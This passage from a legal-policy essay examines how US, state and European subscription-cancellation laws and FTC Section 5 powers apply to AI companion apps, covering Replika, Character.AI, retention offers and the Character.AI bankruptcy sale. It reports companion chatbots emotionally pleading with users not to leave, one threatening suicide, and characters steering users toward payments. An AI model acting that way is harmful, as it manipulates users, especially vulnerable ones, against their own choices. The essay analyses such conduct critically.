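In the Amazon case, customer-service agents mostly appear as another route into Iliad. Other companies have used agents to make cancelling harder. Vonage, an internet telephone company, agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations, including that it forced customers to speak to a live "retention agent" before they could cancel.

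In November 2024 a New York judge, Lyle Frank, ruled in a suit by the state's attorney general that the satellite-radio company Sirius XM had violated ROSCA. Customers who wanted to cancel had to deal with a live agent who was trained to try to keep them first. This is closer to the problem of a chatbot that pleads with users to stay than anything in the Amazon case, because the obstacle was largely talk. Other courts need not follow the decision, since it came from a state trial court. But its reasoning does not seem to depend on the agent being human, so a chatbot that customers had to argue with before they could cancel would raise the same objection.

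The company would have one new defence, which is that a chatbot answers at once, while part of the burden in such cases is waiting for an agent. A single automated question with a working cancel button beside it might well be simpler than a phone call. The chatbot would quickly lose that advantage if it kept giving new reasons to stay.

Cleo AI's app offers cash advances and budgeting help through a chatbot whose persona is known for teasing users about their spending. In March 2025 the FTC accused the company of misleading people about how much money they could get and how soon, and of breaching ROSCA's rules on subscriptions. The FTC alleged that customers who still owed money on an advance could not cancel their subscription until they had repaid it. Cleo agreed to pay $17 million, and in October 2026 the FTC announced $15.8 million in refunds.

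The alleged obstruction was a condition about unpaid advances, not the app's persona, and it would have worked just as well on a plain web form. A customer who was short of money had to repay the advance before cancelling, whatever the app's tone. The case confirms that ROSCA applies to a subscription sold through a chatbot, which was hardly in doubt, but it leaves open whether a persona's persuasion can make cancellation less than simple.

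The FTC has continued to bring subscription cases since the Amazon settlement and the loss of the click-to-cancel rule, including 2026 complaints against the app company Genesis Tech and the telehealth company Hims and Hers. These complaints are only allegations. Because companies usually settle, courts get few chances to define "simple".

### ROSCA inside a companion app

All three ROSCA duties apply to a companion app that sells an automatically renewing plan online, including one that starts as a free trial and becomes paid unless the customer cancels. If the cancel button opened a chat with the persona that the customer had to get through before the charges would stop, the FTC could reuse much of its argument against Iliad. The app would be forcing her to reconsider after she had already asked to leave. If the persona changed the subject, or treated "I'll miss you too" as a decision to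 stay, that would also be diversion.

The claim is much weaker if a separate button cancels the plan immediately while the persona pleads, because the customer can ignore the persona and the mechanism is arguably still simple. It is also weaker for subscriptions bought through a phone's app store, where a companion app's persona doesn't control the cancellation screen. For example, a help page reproduced in the FTC's complaint told customers who had joined Prime through the Android shopping app to manage their membership through Google. A persona could still talk someone out of opening the store's cancellation screen or give false directions to it. False directions would be the easier case for the FTC, because they would make the mechanism harder to find.

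Harm would be harder to prove with an AI companion than it was with Amazon. The FTC treated unused memberships as a sign that Iliad had stopped people from cancelling without persuading them to stay. The stipulated order follows similar logic. People who joined through the disputed sign-up pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period get automatic refunds, while those who used more than ten cannot claim. Measuring use makes sense for a delivery service, but someone whose AI companion begged her not to cancel might keep talking to it every night. Her usage records would look like those of a satisfied customer, so a refund scheme modelled on Amazon's would exclude the people most swayed by the plea.

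Some payments fall outside ROSCA. Maoxiang's "cat food" currency would not count as a negative option if users bought it one pack at a time, because each purchase would need a new decision. A persona could pressure a user to buy more without interfering with any right to stop recurring charges. ROSCA also does not require a company to delete chats or characters.

ROSCA protects people from continuing charges to their own cards and accounts. Free users have no such charge to stop, and the law does not cover what advertisers pay for their attention.

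Paying subscribers are in the same position when they only want to end a chat. Suppose a woman on a monthly plan says goodnight, and her AI companion pleads with her to stay and keeps her talking for another hour. Her bill doesn't change, and she can cancel the plan as easily as before. To act against the plea itself, the FTC would have to use its general power over unfair and deceptive practices.

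## Rules that require a cancel button

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a rule specifying what "simple" cancellation requires under ROSCA. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with its cancellation terms. The agency is now considering a replacement. California, Germany, the European Union and the United Kingdom have written their own requirements. These rules cover ending a subscription. They do not restrict what a persona says to someone who is only ending a conversation and, with one partial exception in EU law, they do not help anyone close an account.

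One example is enough to compare these rules. A woman bought a monthly plan for a companion app on an ordinary payment page. When she types "cancel" to her AI companion, it replies, "After everything we've told each other?" and shows her a cancel button only after she answers.

### At least as easy as signing up

The FTC's *Negative Option Rule* (2024), usually called the click-to-cancel rule, went beyond ROSCA by also covering customers who had joined by phone or in person. The rule dealt with false claims, disclosure and consent, but its best-known part required a way to cancel that was "at least as easy to use" as the way the customer had signed up. Sellers had to let customers cancel through the same medium they had used to sign up, and had to stop the charges immediately. Online, the way to cancel also had to be easy to find when the customer wanted to leave.

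The FTC said it would compare cancelling with signing up on time, burden, expense and ease of use. It did not require cancellation in a single click. A clearly labelled button in the account settings would be enough, as long as the settings were not hard to find. The rule separately required the cancellation mechanism to be simple, presumably because a purely relative standard would let a company with a slow sign-up have an equally slow exit.

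The FTC's rule barred sellers from making online customers deal with "a live or virtual representative (such as a chatbot)" to cancel, unless the customers had dealt with one to sign up. State attorneys general had told the agency that sellers were using chat and text messages for the same abuses as phone calls. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the agency to confirm that web chat was an acceptable way to cancel for anyone who had signed up online. The FTC refused, saying that forcing customers to talk to an agent to cancel, but not to sign up, was one of the main ways sellers obstructed cancellation.

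The companion app in the example would have broken this rule if the chat was the only way to cancel, because the woman had joined through a payment page. If the settings also had a working cancel button that was easy to find, the company could reasonably say that it had not required her to talk to the character. But a companion app is mostly a chat window, and someone who has typed to the same character every day for months may naturally type "cancel" there too. If the app didn't then point her to the button, the FTC could still have argued that the button was not easy to find when she needed it.

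The exception for customers who signed up through a chatbot matters more for companion apps than for most businesses, because the persona may also sell the subscription. For example, a character might say that its photos are for subscribers only and open the payment page. Under the rule's text, the exception depends on whether the customer interacted with a representative "to consent" to the subscription. In a footnote, the FTC described the test more narrowly, as whether the seller had required the customer to use an agent to enrol. On that reading, the exception would not cover a persona that merely advertises the plan, though it might cover one that took the whole order in the chat. Companies would then have had a reason to move their sales into the conversation. Cancelling would still have had to be simple, and as easy as signing up that way.

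### The limit on retention offers that the FTC dropped

The chatbot clause covered whom a customer had to deal with but didn't limit what she had to listen to. The FTC's 2023 draft had gone further, requiring sellers to cancel immediately unless the customer first gave "unambiguously affirmative consent" to receiving a retention offer, or "save". The draft's definition of a save included "reasons to retain the existing offer" as well as discounts and changes to the plan. "After everything we've told each other?" is a reason to stay, so the app would have had to ask the woman whether she wanted to hear from the character before making the appeal, and to cancel at once if she said no.

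In their comments on the draft, companies that sell subscriptions objected to the limit on making offers to customers who are trying to cancel. Cable and wireless companies said that many of these customers really want a cheaper or smaller plan, which they can best arrange by talking to someone. They added that customers might not realise what they would lose, such as access to emergency services. Alarm companies wanted to check that the person cancelling was the customer and not someone trying to disable the alarm. Other commenters pointed out that discounts save people money, and that asking permission to make an offer adds a step to a process that is supposed to be simple. Some argued that the limit violated the constitutional right to free speech, but the FTC rejected that argument.

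Dozens of individual customers described these conversations from their side. One told a radio company's agents for nearly half an hour that he wanted to cancel, but they hung up and he had to start again. Another wrote, "If I wanted to keep it, I would not be calling to cancel it." A third thought cancelling should take no more than about 90 seconds after reaching an agent. Consumer groups and state attorneys general asked for more detailed minimum requirements. The attorneys general, for example, wanted the rule to adopt New York's wording, which requires cancellation to be "cost effective, timely, and easy to use".

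The FTC found that sellers often use retention offers simply as a barrier to cancellation. But it worried that its draft limit on these offers would stop sellers from confirming what customers wanted or warning them about consequences such as losing data, and that some customers would miss lower prices they would have liked. Fixing the draft would have required another round of comments, so the agency left the limit out and said it would consider a new proposal later. It warned that offers that made customers click through sales pitches or wait unreasonably long would still violate the requirement for a simple cancellation mechanism.

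Industry's better arguments justify giving customers information, but not withholding the cancel button until they have received it. An alarm company, for example, can put its warning on the same screen as the button. Checking identity is a separate matter, and the FTC noted that companies already do this with two-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone.

The FTC's example of losing data is hard to apply to companion apps, because the same sentence can be both a warning and a plea to stay. "You'll lose our memories" may be useful to someone who hasn't saved her chats. If the chats stay available on the free version, the statement is false, and the rule's ban on misrepresenting material facts would have covered it. If it is true, the company could still give the warning in its own name, in a plain sentence beside the cancel button.

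Under the final rule, then, a persona could plead with a customer as long as she could ignore it and cancel, but it could not make her argue her way through several appeals first. The law firm Gibson Dunn, which represented businesses that challenged the rule, lists restrictions on "save" attempts among the rule's requirements in *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). This is correct only indirectly, because the rule restricted those attempts only when they got in the way of canceling. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* says more precisely that the final rule allowed retention offers that did not undermine simple cancellation.

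### The missing analysis

Businesses challenged the rule in several federal appeals courts, and the cases ended up together in the Eighth Circuit. The petitioners named in that court's judgment, *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), include an alarm company, the US Chamber of Commerce, the cable industry's association and the Michigan Press Association. Several consumer groups filed briefs supporting the FTC.

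The case depended on a preliminary regulatory analysis that the FTC had not written. The agency must publish this analysis, which sets out the expected costs and benefits and the alternatives, when it proposes a rule that would affect the national economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC had expected this rule to stay below the threshold, but after a hearing on the proposal, an administrative law judge disagreed and called the agency's estimate "clearly unrealistically low", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The FTC had estimated that about 106,000 businesses sold negative options, so an average cost of less than $1,000 per business would reach $100 million.

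The FTC accepted the judge's finding but went ahead without the preliminary analysis, publishing a full analysis only with the finished rule. On 8 July 2025 a three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit held that this was too late and vacated the entire rule. The timing matters because the public can use a preliminary analysis to argue for a cheaper alternative before the agency decides.

According to another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), the court ruled only on this procedural question. It did not decide whether the FTC may require cancelling to be as easy as joining, or stop companies from making customers deal with a chatbot before they can cancel. The agency could in principle adopt the same cancellation terms again after doing the analysis properly.

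The FTC adopted the rule 3–2 along party lines, with Republican commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson voting against it. In a dissent published with the rule, Holyoak criticized the majority for rushing to finish before the presidential election. She also objected to a clause that exposed any company with a subscription to penalties for misrepresenting any material fact, even one unrelated to the subscription. But she identified cancellation as a gap that a narrower rule could lawfully have filled. Although Ferguson had voted against the rule, the agency defended all of it in court after he became chairman, as Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025) notes. The agency did not appeal after it lost.

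### The second attempt

The court's decision restored the 1973 version of the rule, which covers only plans like a book-of-the-month club, where the seller announces each item and sends it unless the customer declines. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that it applied to 25 sellers. Complaints to the agency about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. Both figures appear in the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), the notice with which the agency restarted its rulemaking.

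The FTC might not have tried again. In May 2025 Ferguson had told Congress that the agency protects consumers best by taking bad actors to court, not by spending years on a rule and then defending it. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026) quotes this testimony to explain why the firm had not expected further rulemaking. In December 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, petitioned the FTC for a rule on negative options. The FTC sent a draft notice to the White House for review in January 2026 and published it on 13 March. The notice mentions the petition only in a footnote, so it is hard to tell how much the petition influenced the decision.

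The document is an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, so it contains questions but no proposed rule text. The FTC asked which parts of the vacated rule were still needed, what they would cost businesses of different sizes, and whether some industries should be exempt. It also asked how long customers take to join and to cancel, with separate figures for the fastest and slowest quarters of customers. Much of this looks like preparation for the economic analysis that was missing the first time. The FTC also asked how third parties such as payment and subscription managers affect cancellation. Kelley Drye points out that this matters particularly for subscriptions bought through app stores. Many people pay for companion apps this way.

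The notice reopens the question of retention offers by asking whether it is unfair or deceptive to offer "discounts or other incentives" to stay instead of promptly honouring a request to cancel. It also asks how many customers accept these offers, how much they save, and how much longer cancelling takes for people who decline. Good answers would help settle the dispute over the 2023 draft, in which industry stressed the savings and customers stressed the delay.

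The 2023 draft covered any reason to stay, but the question the agency asked in its 2026 notice is narrower, covering discounts and incentives. A companion that says "After everything we've told each other?" offers neither. The agency also invited comments on any other practice that makes cancelling difficult, so it could still address emotional appeals, but a rule written around discounts would miss them.

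Comments on the FTC's new Negative Option Rule rulemaking closed on 13 April 2026. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) lists a proposed rule, specific amendments, or no action as possible next steps. No proposed rule appears to have followed by early December, which is unsurprising because the previous attempt took about five years from its first notice to the final rule.

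### California's condition: the button stays on the screen

California allows retention offers but regulates how companies present them. Under amendments to its Automatic Renewal Law that apply to contracts made, changed or extended since 1 July 2025, a business may show an online customer a discount, another benefit for staying, or information about the effect of cancelling. Close to this material, it must continuously display a prominent link or button, labelled "click to cancel" or something similar, that lets the customer cancel promptly. On the phone, before making an offer, an agent must tell the caller that she can complete the cancellation at any time by saying she wants to cancel.

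The companion in the example fails this condition because it makes its plea before it shows the button. If the company argues that the condition doesn't apply because a plea is not a discount, a benefit or information about cancelling, then the permission doesn't apply either. The plea would then be an extra step in cancelling, and the same statute forbids steps that "obstruct or delay" an online cancellation.

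A character that pleads with a customer to stay beside a working cancel button is harder to judge. California's law does not ban emotional wording, and a customer who can click immediately has hardly been delayed. The plea might still persuade her to stay, but the law protects her ability to act on a decision to cancel more than it protects the decision itself.

California's approach seems better than the FTC's 2023 draft. It addresses the concerns of companies that want to mention a discount or a warning, without adding a separate question asking whether the customer is willing to hear an offer. The FTC asks in its 2026 notice whether laws like California's have led businesses to make more or fewer offers, so it may be considering a similar rule.

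Other states, including Colorado, Minnesota and New York, have tightened their laws, according to Gibson Dunn. State and local officials enforce these laws. In August 2025, a group of California district attorneys announced a $7.5 million settlement with a meal-delivery company under the state's renewal law. The vacated federal rule would have left stronger state protections in place, so its loss matters most to people in states with weak laws.

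In July 2026, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a rule under which cancelling a subscription may be no harder than starting one (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). Bhat (2026), in *New York City Makes It Easy to Cancel Subscriptions*, calls it the first municipal rule of its kind, and Campbell (2026), in *Mamdani announces new Click-to-Cancel rule for New York City*, presents it as a revival of the lost FTC protection. By the rule's standard, a user who didn't have to answer an emotional question to join should not have to answer one to leave.

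### Withdrawing and terminating in Europe

European law distinguishes two ways to leave a subscription. Withdrawing means undoing the contract during a cooling-off period, normally 14 days for online purchases, without giving a reason. Terminating means ending the contract for the future, on whatever notice the contract and the law allow.

The difference between withdrawing and terminating can be worth most of a year's fees. Someone who buys an annual plan on 1 March and regrets it on 10 March can withdraw and get her money back, minus a charge for the days of service provided if she had asked for it to start immediately. By June she can only terminate, which stops the plan from renewing but usually doesn't release her from the rest of the year.

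| | Germany's cancellation button | EU withdrawal function | UK subscription regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 312k of the Civil Code | Article 11a of the Consumer Rights Directive | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 |
| Kind of exit | Terminating | Withdrawing | Both |
| When the customer can use it | At any time | During the cooling-off period | Cooling-off periods after joining and after some renewals; termination at other times |
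| Wording | "Verträge hier kündigen" (cancel contracts here), then "jetzt kündigen" (cancel now) | "Withdraw from contract here", then "confirm withdrawal" | The Act prescribes no button text |
| Start | 1 July 2022 | 19 June 2026 | Postponed from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest |

Germany's rule requires two cancellation buttons on websites where consumers can enter a continuing contract for a paid service. The first must lead directly to a page where customers identify themselves and the contract. The second sends the cancellation notice, and the company must immediately confirm receipt. Businesses may label the buttons differently from the law's wording if their labels are equally clear. The buttons and the page must be permanently available and easy to reach.

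A German company that let customers cancel only through the companion's chat would break this rule even if the character never pleaded, because the law requires a button that customers can find without asking. If the company had the required buttons on its website and the character pleaded only in the chat, section 312k would probably not apply to the plea. The woman may also have a simpler argument, that her typed "cancel" might already have ended the contract on the next possible date, whatever the character answered. Under German law a notice of termination takes effect when it reaches the other party, and standard terms generally can't require more than a written message. She would have to show that a message to the persona counts as a message to the company, and that "cancel" was clear enough.

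In Germany, if a company doesn't provide the required buttons and confirmation page, the customer can terminate at any time without notice. This penalty is unusually direct because the customer doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act, whereas Americans relying on the FTC do. If the company complies, the button makes it easier to give notice but doesn't shorten the contract.

The EU's withdrawal function similarly has one step to start and another to confirm, but it applies only to the cooling-off period. It covers contracts made through apps as well as websites. The trader must display it prominently, keep it available for the whole period, and send customers who use it a confirmation that records the date and time. If a trader doesn't tell customers about their right to withdraw, including where to find the function, the cooling-off period can last 12 months longer.

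If the woman typed "cancel" on the tenth day and her companion showed the withdrawal function only after an appeal, the app would fail these requirements, because the function should already have been visible. In the third month, the function would no longer help her. The EU does not yet require a general termination button like Germany's.

Companies may dispute whether these rules cover companion apps. Consumers can lose the right to withdraw from a purchase of digital content, such as a downloaded film, once they agree to immediate delivery and acknowledge that they will lose the right. A companion app that generates new replies every day looks more like a continuing digital service, which consumers can normally still withdraw from after first using it.

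The right to withdraw can also apply to a free service if the consumer provides personal data that the company uses for more than running the service or meeting legal duties. This is the partial exception for closing an account. A new user of a free companion app may be able to withdraw in the first 14 days. The company must then generally stop using content she created, while data-protection law governs her personal data. Withdrawing does not generally entitle her to have the character deleted, and the right applies when she has the least to lose.

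The British Act is less specific about buttons, but it requires companies to let customers end a subscription in a straightforward way, without steps that are not reasonably necessary. Customers who signed up online must be able to cancel online. The Act also gives customers a new cooling-off period when a free or discounted trial turns into a full-price subscription, and when a contract renews for a year or more. The first of these would help someone who forgot about a companion app's free trial. These rules apply only once ministers bring the relevant sections into force, so a company cannot work out from the Act's 2024 date when it must comply.

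Under the British test, the company would have to explain why it was reasonably necessary for a customer to answer "After everything we've told each other?" to stop a monthly payment, which would be hard to do. It could defend asking which of two plans she meant to cancel, or asking her to confirm her choice. If the character's appeal appeared beside a working cancel button, the company could say that reading it was not a step in cancelling, and the Act's rule on ending contracts would help her much less.

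## The complaints against Replika and Character.AI

Subscription law doesn't help a user whose chatbot pleads with her at bedtime to keep talking, because the plea doesn't change her bill. In the United States, that leaves Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. No court appears to have decided whether such a plea violates Section 5. Advocacy groups have asked the FTC to act against Replika, and the agency has questioned other companies. Families and state officials have sued Character.AI, mostly over other harms.

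### What three groups alleged about Replika

On 28 January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company that owns Replika. Their complaint is 67 pages long, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). Everything in the complaint is an allegation. Anyone can send the FTC such a request, and the agency does not have to act on it. Luka did not respond to a request for comment for *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025).

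Adam Billen of Encode called Replika a platform "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data". Those three losses roughly match the three kinds of exit, but the practices the groups described happen earlier, when people join, grow attached and pay.

| Alleged practice | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Advertisements promise therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstate research and use invented testimonials | Joining |
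| The design makes the character seem as human as possible and encourages emotional dependence | Staying, and so indirectly every kind of exit |
| The character sends a blurred "romantic" image, and clicking on it opens an offer of the premium version | Paying |
| Messages about upgrading arrive at emotionally or sexually charged moments | Paying |

Neither Chow nor the groups' own summary, Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), describes an obstacle to cancelling a subscription or deleting an account. The complaint predates the farewell study, so it could not cite that study's evidence about Replika's goodbyes.

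The evidence is strongest on advertising. The groups said some testimonials came from people who did not exist but displayed real people's social media handles, a claim an investigator could check quickly. Dependence is harder to establish. Chow describes a 2023 study in which Replika's characters gave "presents" and started conversations about confessing love, and users became attached in as little as two weeks. Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, calls this "love-bombing". But other research Chow mentions found that such apps could also support people, and becoming attached to a product is not in itself an injury.

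Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had answered earlier criticism by telling the *Washington Post* that a company can't account for everything people say in a chat. That is a fair answer to a stray remark from a language model, but it doesn't explain a blurred picture that leads to a payment page, because someone has to build that feature.

The FTC has not announced an investigation of Luka or a case against it in response. It usually keeps investigations confidential, so one may exist. Twelve days before the groups filed, the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing a risk of harm to children. EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) notes that the agency gave no details of what it had found.

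### Is "I need you" a deceptive claim?

The groups alleged both unfair and deceptive practices under Section 5. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. An invented testimonial about a treatment for loneliness would easily meet this test.

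"Please don't leave, I need you!", a reply from the farewell study, is a more difficult case. It is certainly a representation, since it is a statement that the character has a need. The company would answer that the line is fiction and that an adult who has downloaded an AI companion knows the software doesn't need them. This defence is good for an app presented as a storytelling game but weaker for Replika, which, Chow reports, advertises that its users forget they are talking to an AI. Replika's characters also keep a "diary" of supposed thoughts and feelings. When a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so a company that advertises to lonely people can't rely on how a sceptic who isn't lonely would understand the line.

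A user can be moved by a character without believing it has feelings, as people are when they watch films. The FTC might do better to argue that Luka withheld information. If Luka had tested several farewell messages and kept the one that produced the longest chats, it would have hidden a commercial purpose behind the character's distress. The agency would need internal records to show this, because no one can tell from the wording of a plea whether anyone at the company chose it.

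Materiality covers how people use a product as well as what they buy, so staying in a chat could count. But in the farewell experiments, the most deceptive line, an appeal to the character's feelings, was among the least effective and barely delayed people. The "one more thing" line worked best, and it is hardly false if the character then says something.

A false statement of fact would make a simpler case, because nobody would have to decide whether the character has feelings. For example, a user who wants to close her account might stay because a character tells her that the company can never restore their conversations, when in fact it keeps them for a year. The FTC is used to such cases. In its complaint over Sendit, an anonymous-messaging app popular with teenagers, the FTC alleged that the man in charge knew of complaints about fake messages and unfair purchases. Unlike someone who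 gets a fake message and isn't told that no friend wrote it, a Replika user at least knows she is talking to a machine.

### Lost time, distress and the off switch

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone, but the FTC must then prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

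These limits date back to a dispute that began in 1978, when the FTC proposed restricting television advertisements for sugary foods on children's programmes. The *Washington Post* mocked the agency as a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. In 1980 the FTC answered its critics in Congress with a policy statement on unfairness, and in 1994 Congress wrote the three-part test into law.

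The FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness weakens the case for banning chatbots from making users feel guilty when they say goodbye. It says that substantial injury usually means losing money or facing a risk to health or safety, and that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". But a small harm to a great many people can be substantial, and emotional effects might also count in an extreme case. The FTC's example was the law against harassing late-night calls from debt collectors. A persona that keeps messaging a user after she has said goodnight somewhat resembles those calls, though she chose to use it and can silence it.

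Lost time is difficult to assess as an injury. If a chatbot's plea to stay delays someone by one minute every night, she loses about six hours a year, and millions of users would together lose millions of hours. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a case about unauthorised cheques, a federal appeals court took into account the time and trouble people spent getting their money back. However, those people had lost money first, and none of them had enjoyed the process. Someone who stays another hour with her AI companion may have enjoyed most of it, and she may not be sure which parts she enjoyed.

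Harm to health would be a firmer basis. The Character.AI user who broke up with her character was frightened when it threatened suicide, and the same threat could do much more harm to someone who is already unwell. The groups behind the Replika complaint also warned of addiction and anxiety. Some research that Chow cites supports those worries, but it concerns use of the app as a whole. To challenge the farewell message in particular, the FTC would have to show that the message, rather than months of conversation before it, caused the harm or made it likely.

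The company's best defence is that a user can close the app. Courts ask whether consumers had reason to expect the harm and a way to avoid it. A new user doesn't expect her companion to beg her to stay, but after ten nights she does, and she can still close the app. The FTC could reply that its 1980 statement covers practices that create or exploit an obstacle to free decisions, including undue influence over highly susceptible people. If an app has made a user dependent on it, she may find it hard to close even though doing so takes one tap.

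That reply is right for some users, but without a limit it would also cover television cliffhangers. One possible limit is repetition, since a character that ignores a third goodbye is no longer just playing a scene. Another is what the company knows about the user. State attorneys general quoted in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) say that Character.AI assigned risk scores to users it had flagged. A company that has marked a user as vulnerable can hardly claim that it expected her to ignore a character's plea to stay.

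Age would matter for the same reason. Fairplay and NCOSE's *Request for Investigation of Roblox Corporation* (2026) asks the FTC to treat "engagement-maximizing design features" on the gaming platform Roblox as a possible Section 5 violation, and bases its argument on the users' youth. A claim about an adult who stayed up too late would be much weaker.

If the FTC could prove an unavoidable injury, the company would struggle to show benefits that outweigh it. Those benefits would have to come from the plea to stay, not from companionship in general. In the farewell study, the app Flourish provided companionship without any manipulative goodbyes. Some people do want a clingy character, but a company could let them choose one without imposing it on everyone else.

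Winning a Section 5 case might not achieve much for the FTC. Unlike under ROSCA, the agency generally can't collect civil penalties for a first violation, and refunds make little sense for a user whose bill never changed. The most likely result would be an order to stop the practice.

### What the FTC asked seven companies

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, not including Luka, to provide information about companion products. Their answers could fill some of the gaps in the evidence. The FTC used a legal power that lets it require reports for a study without accusing companies of anything. Each company had 45 days to respond, and an official had to swear to the answers.

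Several of the order's 23 items concern motive. The FTC asked for any connection a company had drawn between revenue and the time people spend on its product. It also asked about plans to "materially increase the frequency or duration" of chats and about features likely to have that effect, whether or not they were designed to. Companies had to report the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of minutes per session and per day for each age group. The 95th percentile is useful because an average doesn't show how much time the people who find it hardest to stop spend on the product.

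The FTC also demanded all research on what affects the length of chats. Its definition of research includes A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users, and outside studies that the company has read. A company that had compared two farewell messages would have to hand over the results, which are the evidence an omission claim needs.

The order contains much less about cancelling paid subscriptions. Companies had to report monthly totals of subscribers and new subscribers, from which the FTC can estimate how many people left. The FTC did not ask how subscribers cancelled or what the character told them when they tried.

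The agency had published no findings by early December 2026. Its similar study of social media companies took from December 2020 to September 2024, so the wait is not unusual. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and a year later the chairman who oversaw the companion orders, wrote in a partly dissenting statement on that study that regulators should not create "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He was discussing targeted advertising, but the same objection would make it hard for him to treat a user's guilt as an injury, though it would not stop him from acting against a false statement or a practice that endangers children.

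### The "national nanny" objection

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that an AI company may be deceiving users if it steers its model away from accurate answers without telling them. President Trump had asked for such a statement in a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. The FTC named Colorado's AI law as one that appears to push companies to alter their models' output.

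Keith Fentonmiller, writing in Techdirt, argues that the FTC is acting as a nanny again, as it did in 1978. He objects that the agency identified no false advertisement and no deceived consumer, and that it would be judging the content of answers. His example is Truthly, a chatbot that discloses its Catholic outlook but also promises the truth, and so might face a false-advertising charge for giving religious answers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also opposes the draft. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urge the agency to withdraw it and go back to protecting consumers.

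The reply to the charge of paternalism is that the draft lets companies build what they like if they tell people about it. The law firm BCLP (2026) points out that the draft emphasises disclosure and does not prohibit conduct outright. Another firm, Reed Smith (2026), says a company could comply by repeatedly and clearly disclosing that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users expect. This largely answers the charge, because an informed adult can still choose a slanted chatbot, but it doesn't answer Fentonmiller's complaint that nobody has shown a consumer who was fooled.

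The FTC's theory would apply fairly well to manipulative goodbyes, because a company that tunes its characters to prolong chats is steering their output towards an objective that users don't expect. But the theory relies on years of marketing in which AI companies presented their products as giving the most reliable answer possible (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026). Companion apps sell affection, so the FTC would have to rely on a different promise, perhaps that the character is a supportive friend. The remedy would also be weak, because a company could add a line to its app saying that characters may ask users to stay, and most people would stop noticing it within a week.

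The nanny objection is stronger against an unfairness claim, because the FTC would be deciding how chatbots may say goodbye to adults even when nobody has misled them. Limiting the claim to children, or to characters that keep talking after a user has said goodbye repeatedly, would answer much of this objection.

The FTC also confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), neither CBS nor ABC described the specific conduct under examination, so there is no basis yet for linking the investigation to companion characters or to how easily users can leave.

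### Character.AI and the users' chats

The best-known lawsuits against Character.AI concern the deaths and self-harm of teenagers. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024, sued the company over his relationship with one of its characters, and other families later sued too. Dupré reports that Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits earlier in 2026. The families alleged emotional dependence, which might make it hard for a user to leave, but the settlements did not decide whether the company had unlawfully kept anyone in a conversation.

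Kentucky's attorney general also sued, alleging that the technology "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions", according to the complaint as quoted by Frankfurt Kurnit. The allegation is relevant to easy exit because users who close their accounts lose those disclosures or leave them in the company's files.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day that would shrink over the following weeks (Fortune, 2025). The Kentucky Attorney General objected that minors could still use other features, including one called Stories. The change shows that a company can choose to limit chats on its companion app, although Character.AI acted partly because of pressure from regulators.

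When Character.AI's owner went bankrupt, users' chat histories were among the assets for sale. Giella reports in Newsweek that the opening offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition covered the consumer platform and its user data. A judge approved the company as lead bidder after learning that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind it. The company's winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The whole bid, which also covered the brand and the AI models, comes to about $1.50 for each American account that the states counted.

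The sale is not final. The court has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the deal around the end of the month.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the original sale contract depended on a court order allowing users' chats to move without further consent. The states objected that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data. If the states are right, a user who closes her account after the sale could lose her character while the new owner keeps her chats.

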